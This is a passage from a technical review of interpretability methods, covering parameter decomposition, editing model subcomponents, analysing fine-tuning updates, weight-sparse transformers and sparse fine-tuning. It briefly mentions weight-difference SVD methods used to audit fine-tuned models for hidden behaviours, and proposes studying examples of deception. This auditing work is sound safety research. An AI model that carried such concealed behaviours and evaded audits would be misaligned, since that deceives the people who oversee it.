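| Subcomponents kept at each token | Loss | Share of original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
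| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When only the important subcomponents remain, the model's perplexity rises from about 15 to between 19 and 20, the level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10% by the same measure, though figures from such different models are hard to compare.

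In the row with random strengths, the unimportant subcomponents are at about half strength on average. The loss is lower than when they are off, so together they still do something useful.

The adversary's results are less reassuring. The table gives the divergence from the original model's predictions after more and more steps of searching for harmful removals:

| Steps of the adversary | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
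|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So within 160 steps, the adversary has made the model confidently wrong by weakening only parts that VPD had labelled unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this may not matter in practice if nobody is likely to choose such a combination. Their argument is reasonable for an edit to one or two subcomponents but weaker for fine-tuning, which also uses gradients to adjust many parts of the weights at once and could find combinations that a random test would miss.

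Simply removing subcomponents can be misleading, as one prediction shows. After an opening angled bracket and the text "u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of only 14 subcomponents that produces this prediction when all the others are off. The same set failed completely when an adversary controlled the others.

They also searched with the adversary on and found a much larger set. From this set, they removed the subcomponents in layer 1's attention output at the last token. When everything outside the set was turned off, the model still predicted the bracket with a probability of almost 1, as if layer 1 didn't matter. The same removal lowered the probability to 0.015 in the full model and to 0.021 with the adversary on. A small set of parts can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour on its own even if the full model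 produces it differently.

### Subcomponents across heads and layers

VPD can also decompose attention, which has been difficult for SAEs and transcoders. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Each head has its own slice of the query and key matrices. VPD decomposes the whole matrices, so one subcomponent can read a single direction of the residual stream and write to the slices of all six heads.

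Take a query subcomponent u_Q v_Qᵀ and a key subcomponent u_K v_Kᵀ. If x is the current token's activation and y an earlier token's, the pair adds

(v_Q·x)(u_Q·u_K)(v_K·y)

to a head's attention score, where the middle product uses only that head's slice. The formula leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens. A head's full score is the sum over all such pairs.

Most of the query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have weight in every head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share a computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues examined one query-key pair in detail. The query subcomponent is important at 97% of tokens and the key subcomponent at nearly all of them. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens. Their weights are largest in the head that would normally be called the previous token head, but they have the same effect in other heads. Removing the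 query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had very little effect.

Many functions will need subcomponents from several matrices, so researchers have to group those subcomponents. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten grouping methods on 20 decomposed toy networks with known groups. Grouping subcomponents that are important on the same inputs scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best gradient-based method scored 0.25.

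In the 67-million-parameter model, grouping by joint importance also did best. For "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", Mayner selected groups that seemed to support the prediction "her". Those groups alone restored 99.9% of the difference in the log-probability of "her" between the model with everything off and with everything on. Groups from two gradient-based methods restored almost none of it. But the groups based on joint importance also disrupted unrelated text more, so they may be less specific to the behaviour.

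Another limitation of joint importance is that VPD's grouping method only compares subcomponents at the same token. The query and key parts of an induction head work at different tokens, so the method could fail to group them.

### Rewriting an emoticon

If a subcomponent performs a function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the output matrix of layer 2's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They changed one of the six to try to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o".

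The edit keeps the direction that this subcomponent reads and replaces the direction it writes with one that raises the model's score for "o". The subcomponent's response to emoticons is negative, so the edit reverses the sign of the new direction. The edit has rank one and can change all 2.4 million weights of the matrix.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" at these places and leave the model's other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text in general.

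| | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters trained on 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
| Adapters trained on 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

The edit worked, but ordinary training did better once it had enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and the example as cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first editing technique they tried. The new direction passes through another layer before it reaches the output, and a better choice might disturb that layer less.

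The test also leaves out some emoticons because it measures the probability of "o" only where the edited subcomponent is active. An emoticon that activates only the other five subcomponents would not count, although the goal was to change all emoticons.

### Removing German with one number

A 2026 follow-up experiment at Goodfire, the company where much of the VPD team works, used the same decomposition for fine-tuning. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Instead of adding new matrices, the researcher trained multipliers for existing subcomponents. For a single subcomponent, the new matrix is

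W + (m − 1)u vᵀ

where m starts at 1 and is the only number that training can change. The experiment thus amplifies, suppresses or reverses something the model already has.

The first version trained 16 multipliers, one for each of the subcomponents ranked most relevant to German. It worked well with little data, but it also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher had asked an AI agent to preserve English, and the agent took this literally, using only English text in the part of the training that protects other abilities. The subcomponents' labels suggested a remedy, since most described foreign languages in general and only one, in the value matrix of layer 3's attention, mentioned German alone.

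Training only that subcomponent's multiplier gave the best result with little data. The table compares this method with rank-one and rank-four adapters. The German figures show how much text was needed to reduce German predictions to chance level while raising the English loss by less than 0.1 nats. The last column shows results from runs with 2,048 tokens of German.

| What was trained | Numbers trained | German tokens needed | Other languages damaged |
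|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | 1 | About 4 | Italian |
| Rank-one adapter in the same matrix | 1,536 | More than 4, fewer than 32 | French, Spanish, Italian |
| Rank-one adapters in all 24 matrices | 55,000 | 32 | French, Spanish, Italian |
| Rank-four adapters in all 24 matrices | 221,000 | 32 | The same, less severely |

The most useful comparison is with the adapter confined to the same matrix. Both the adapter and the multiplier make a rank-one change to the same 768 × 768 matrix and can alter all 589,824 of its weights, but only the adapter damaged the model's French and Spanish. The difference is in the choice of directions, as with ROME.

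Changing the subcomponent damaged the model's Italian because the subcomponent responds to Italian too, which its label left out. Incomplete labels are a problem for anyone who chooses subcomponents by label, but the researcher could find the cause here by looking more closely at the texts that activate the changed subcomponent.

The figure of four tokens leaves out the data used to find the subcomponent. VPD trained for 400,000 steps with 64 texts of 512 tokens per step, or about 13 billion tokens. That is a quarter of the amount the model was trained on, and it included the German text from which the subcomponent and its label came. The comparison with adapters therefore shows how little data an edit needs once a decomposition exists. The adapters also gained more from extra data and eventually overtook the version with 16 multipliers.

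It is also unclear whether the result needs parameter decomposition. An SAE would also have been trained on plenty of German and might have a suitable latent. The researcher pointed out that an SAE latent is a direction in activation space and has no exact counterpart as a change to the weights. One could still set a German latent to zero while the model runs and compare the side effects, but nobody has reported that comparison for this model.

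The experiment doesn't show that the model's knowledge of German is stored in one subcomponent either. The better of two solutions made m negative, which reverses what the subcomponent writes. If switching it off had been enough, training could have stopped at m = 0. A model that knew no German would still do better than chance, because it would predict spaces and punctuation. The edit probably works by sending later computations a misleading signal about the language. VPD tests only multipliers from 0 to 1, so its training gives no assurance about the side effects of negative ones.

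### Expressing an update in subcomponents

Both edits began with a chosen subcomponent. Interpreting ordinary fine-tuning means working in the other direction, from a known update ΔW to the subcomponents it changed. The simplest description would be

ΔW = a₁u₁v₁ᵀ + a₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each coefficient aᵢ says how much fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a subcomponent.

Such coefficients may not exist. Suppose the subcomponents are f₁f₁ᵀ, f₂f₂ᵀ and f₃f₃ᵀ, built from the three directions at 120° in the earlier example, with f₁ = (1, 0). These matrices are symmetric, so every combination of them is too. The update with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) is antisymmetric, so no rescaling of the three can produce any part of it.

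When coefficients do exist, they may not be unique. Add a fourth subcomponent f₄f₄ᵀ with f₄ = (0, 1). Then

f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = ½f₁f₁ᵀ + 1½f₄f₄ᵀ

because both sides have ½ and 1½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same update could mean that fine-tuning strengthened the second and third subcomponents or the first and fourth.

In the language model, the first problem is much larger than the second. Updates to the value matrix of layer 3 have 589,824 dimensions, one per weight. VPD had 1,024 subcomponents for this matrix, so rescaling them can only produce updates in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. Across all 24 matrices, the 38,912 subcomponents cover at most 0.14% of the 28 million dimensions. The value matrix's subcomponents are overcomplete in another sense, since they have 1,024 read directions for a stream with 768 dimensions.

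As a baseline for describing updates with the subcomponents, a random update would have on average about 0.14% of its squared norm in their span. A fine-tuning update with 5% in the span would be far above chance, but the subcomponents would still fail to describe most of the change.

A richer description of fine-tuning also includes terms of the form uᵢvⱼᵀ, which connect the read direction of one subcomponent to the write direction of another. The German experiment's write-up suggests training along such combinations, so that a model could learn new functions within a framework that people choose in advance. With 1,024 subcomponents, there are 1,048,576 combinations, more than the matrix's 589,824 weights. If the read and write directions each span all 768 dimensions, every update can be described in more than one way. Choosing the shortest description would bring back the kind of choice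 that made SAE counts hard to interpret.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar use for gradients: describing each training step as strengthening, weakening or modifying existing subcomponents, plus a part outside their span that may be new. They haven't tested this, and the part outside the span would be difficult to interpret because it could be a newly learned function or a change to an old function that the decomposition describes badly.

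Si and colleagues (2025) found that full fine-tuning mainly amplifies the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which makes it more plausible that updates mostly rescale existing parts. However, singular directions are mutually perpendicular and need not match VPD's subcomponents. The extent of rescaling may also depend on the kind of training, since the reinforcement learning updates described earlier tended to avoid the principal weights.

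Even exact coefficients would not fully explain the new behaviour. A subcomponent with a coefficient of zero can act differently after fine-tuning if its inputs from an earlier layer have changed. Its label, which comes from the base model, may then no longer describe what it does.

### Decomposing fine-tuned models

Decomposing the fine-tuned model afresh and comparing the results with the original decomposition would show many differences even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, because two runs on the same model give subcomponents with an average best match of only 0.28. SAEs trained separately on two models have the same problem.

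Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the update itself, which would avoid this comparison. In *SVD and VPD*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) applied the method to a 13-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, but decomposed the fine-tuned weights rather than their difference from the base model. In two MLP output matrices in the later layers, about two subcomponents were active per token, while one matrix in layer 5 needed 93 of its 128 subcomponents. bigsnarfdude interprets these results as showing what fine-tuning added.

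The evidence doesn't support that reading. The base model wasn't decomposed, so the same pattern could have come from its earlier training. The run also stopped at 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps. Its 128 rank-one pieces can add up to a matrix of rank 128 at most, but the matrix they are meant to reproduce may have a rank as high as 5,120.

bigsnarfdude applied singular value decomposition to the difference itself. The strongest output direction of the change in layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction already linked to an authoritative style of writing. In the other layers tested, the similarity was below 0.15. This is a more direct clue to what fine-tuning changed, but it comes from one model and one known direction.

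Others have used the same technique more systematically. *Weight-Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* reports that the top singular directions of an update often correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning, but acknowledges that the approach assumes singular directions are the right basis and can't handle superposition. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reduces each update to rank one and uses the result to look for hidden behaviours. This succeeded in 85% to 98% of cases for one type of fine-tuned model but only 18% to 38% for another, which had learned from transcripts. Singular directions take little compute to find and are almost always unique, but they aren't necessarily the units in which a model learned its new behaviour.

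VPD assumes that each input needs only a few mechanisms, instead of assuming that directions are perpendicular. The explainer *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* calls this assumption of few mechanisms central to SPD. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter objected that the circuits most worth finding may be active at a large share of tokens, especially after fine-tuning. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found the previous-token pair, which is active almost everywhere. But he or she conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token. Fine-tuning that changes the tone of every answer could produce such circuits.

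## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

Some researchers train models whose individual weights and neurons are readable from the start, whereas parameter decomposition looks for readable parts in an existing model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

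Training starts with a dense model. After every step of AdamW, a variant of Adam, the procedure keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training and then stays fixed. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if a later step makes it large enough to be kept.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights pushes features towards the axes of the residual stream during training, which gives the stream a privileged basis. A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read all of a concept whose direction uses 100 coordinates, but only one if the concept lies along a single coordinate. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the values that each layer reads from the stream. Rotating the stream would change which values are kept, so it would generally change the output, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

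### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it. A circuit is a set of nodes connected by edges, which are nonzero weights. Each node is a neuron, an attention channel (one coordinate inside a head), or a residual stream coordinate that a layer reads or writes.

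They gave each node a switch and trained the switches to minimize a combination of the task's loss and the number of nodes kept. A switched-off node stays at its average activation for every token. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

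Counting edges favours sparse models partly by definition, because a dense matrix has a nonzero weight between nearly every pair of nodes it connects. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. So counting edges doesn't fully explain the advantage, which varies with the task.

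### How one model closes a string

In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and most of the work happens in four components:

| Component | Role |
|---|---|
| Neuron 985, first MLP layer | Positive at an opening quote of either kind |
| Neuron 460, first MLP layer | Positive at a double quote, negative at a single one |
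| Key channel 1, head 82 in layer 10 | Reads the signal from neuron 985 |
| Value channel 0, head 82 in layer 10 | Reads the signal from neuron 460 |

At the end of the string, head 82 has a positive query that hardly depends on the text. Its attention score is therefore high only where the key is positive, which is at the opening quote. The head copies the value from there to the last token, and the sign of that value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

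These four components have 41 edges in the whole model. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 connect the components to the rest of the network. In another circuit, which counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges. Gao and colleagues hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and found that some of the first circuit's nodes, but not all, have a single meaning across all the training text.

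### Pruning can find the wrong circuit

Drori's other results show that a small, readable circuit is not necessarily the one the model uses. In one test, the model had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The task is nonsense, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", required about 10 nodes.

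Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of such prompts right, but many of the pruned circuits gave the right answer almost no probability.

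Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse. The small set of subcomponents that predicted a closing bracket in the previous section had the same problem.

Predictions about the unpruned model are therefore better evidence. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should weaken the signal. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

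### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time without pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. To pass, a description had to undo at least 75% of the damage this way, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. A description counted as robust only if it also passed on ten further samples of text.

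| Model | Weights that are zero | Sampled nonzero weights with a robust description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | None required | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | None required | 0.4% |

One weight in the code model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers of a particular length.

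Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the sixfold difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. But most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some may have several functions, and others may have one that the programs couldn't express, since the programs mostly used a few neighbouring tokens. The success rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four tested models stayed the same.

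### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip multiplies dense matrices about 16 times as fast as it does other arithmetic, but the fast circuits usually can't be used when the nonzero weights are scattered.

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes task circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

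They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. They also ran mixtures that switch from one model to the other partway through, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions. Each bridge resembles an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual-stream coordinates.

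In a four-layer pair, they took a coordinate of the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes and changed it to its value for a single quote. The bridge translated this change into one for the dense model, and the dense model's probability of predicting a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment with a coordinate that helps predict a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

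These results are preliminary. They identify a direction in the dense model's activations that affects a behaviour, but not the dense weights responsible for it. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

### A sparse model and a sparse update

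A sparse model has few nonzero weights, while a sparse update changes few weights in a model that may have no zeros. Suppose reinforcement learning changes 5% of the weights in a dense model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. A typical neuron has about 205 changed input weights, but it still takes input from all 4,096 coordinates, and nearly every feature contributes to each coordinate. Nothing in the original training pushed any of those weights toward a single function, and fine-tuning a few of them doesn't either.

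Sparse training limits the number of nonzero weights across the whole model. In the string-closing circuit, the four main components have about ten connections each, whereas a neuron in a dense MLP layer has 4,096 when the residual stream has 2,048 coordinates. If features also lie along the coordinate axes, changing one weight changes the coupling between one pair of features, as in the 4 × 4 example with features e₁ to e₄.

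In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers behind the sparse models writes that zero weights guarantee sparse interactions if we treat the neurons and residual stream coordinates as the features. This condition is essential because a single weight can serve several functions where a coordinate still carries several features.

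Sparse and dense models may differ less in their neurons than in their residual streams. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. An update confined to a few neurons may therefore be easier to interpret than one spread across the residual stream's coordinates, but the reinforcement learning updates described earlier were not confined to a few neurons.

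### Fine-tuning a sparse model

A weight-sparse transformer would be a good model for testing a localization claim. One could fine-tune it on a new task, list the connections that changed, and check whether they affect anything besides that task. No published study seems to have done this. The fine-tuning would have to keep the model sparse, because ordinary training would soon make it dense. One option is to train only the existing connections. Another is to keep only the largest weights after each step, as in the original training, and this would also allow new connections to form.

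The closest work is Sheng and Fu's *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026). They trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs. Some of the models were dense, and others had 25% to 90% of their weights at zero. Some tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and others combined several. They trained the models with supervised learning first, then with reinforcement learning on only the tasks that combined rules.

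For each combined task, they extracted a circuit and identified the nodes that were not in the simpler tasks' circuits. They then replaced these nodes' activations with averages in a model that had 75% of its weights at zero and had undergone reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

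This looks like a local change, but Sheng and Fu didn't measure which weights reinforcement learning had changed. There were also many extra nodes, from about 3,000 to 20,500 of roughly 82,000, depending on the task. The same intervention left the simpler tasks almost intact in dense models too. It also reduced accuracy on one combined task from 99.5% to zero, without harming the simpler ones, in a sparse model that had received only supervised training on a broader set of examples. So the separation between simple and combined tasks doesn't require sparse weights or reinforcement learning.

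A model in which 75% of the weights are zero is still much denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. If its residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, each neuron has nonzero input weights for 512 of them on average.

### Fine-tuning with dictionary atoms

Another approach leaves the original model dense and makes the fine-tuned part sparse in a learned basis. Chen, Yu and colleagues, in *Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks*, presented such a method at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They freeze the original weights and add a new term to each attention layer's output:

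ΔO = σ(AXWₛ)D

X contains the tokens' activations and A the attention weights. Training sets Wₛ and D. Each row of D is a direction called an atom, and σ sets most atoms' coefficients to zero at each token, so only a few contribute to the output. The transcoder adapters described earlier have a similar form, but they are trained to imitate a model that has already been fine-tuned, whereas fine-tuning trains these atoms directly.

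Measured by update sparsity, this method changes none of the original weights, but the matrices it adds are dense. For an image generator with 616 million parameters, they contain about 17 million numbers, compared with 4 million for LoRA. The method is sparse in that few atoms are active at once.

In a small test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to clean up noisy images of the digits 5 to 9, then fine-tuned it on the digit 3 using 100 atoms in each of two layers. Given the same noisy input, the model produced an 8 without the atoms and a 3 with them. This change needed only 12 atoms, each of which altered a different part of the image. In the larger generator, about 40 atoms were enough to reproduce an object from a single training image, and four kept its basic pose and colour.

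They also compared a rank-one LoRA update with a version of their method that allowed one active atom. Both reproduced the training image from its original prompt, but when the prompt changed slightly, only LoRA's images degraded. A plausible reason is that σ, which LoRA lacks, can switch an atom off when the input hardly matches it. This evidence consists only of example images.

A larger comparison covered 30 subjects and 25 prompts. With 4% of coefficients active, the method scored 0.231 for following the prompt, compared with 0.218 for LoRA, and similarity to the training images was about the same (0.713 and 0.711). The method trained about four times as many parameters as LoRA, so sparsity may not explain the whole improvement.

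The results support the claim that a few learned directions can carry a new visual concept and that adding or removing these directions gives some control over the image. They don't establish that an atom corresponds to one feature. With 1% of coefficients active, increasing the dictionary from 16 to 2,048 atoms made images more faithful to the training images but slightly worse at following the prompt. A localization claim would also require testing whether images unrelated to the new concept stay the same, which the main experiments don't do.
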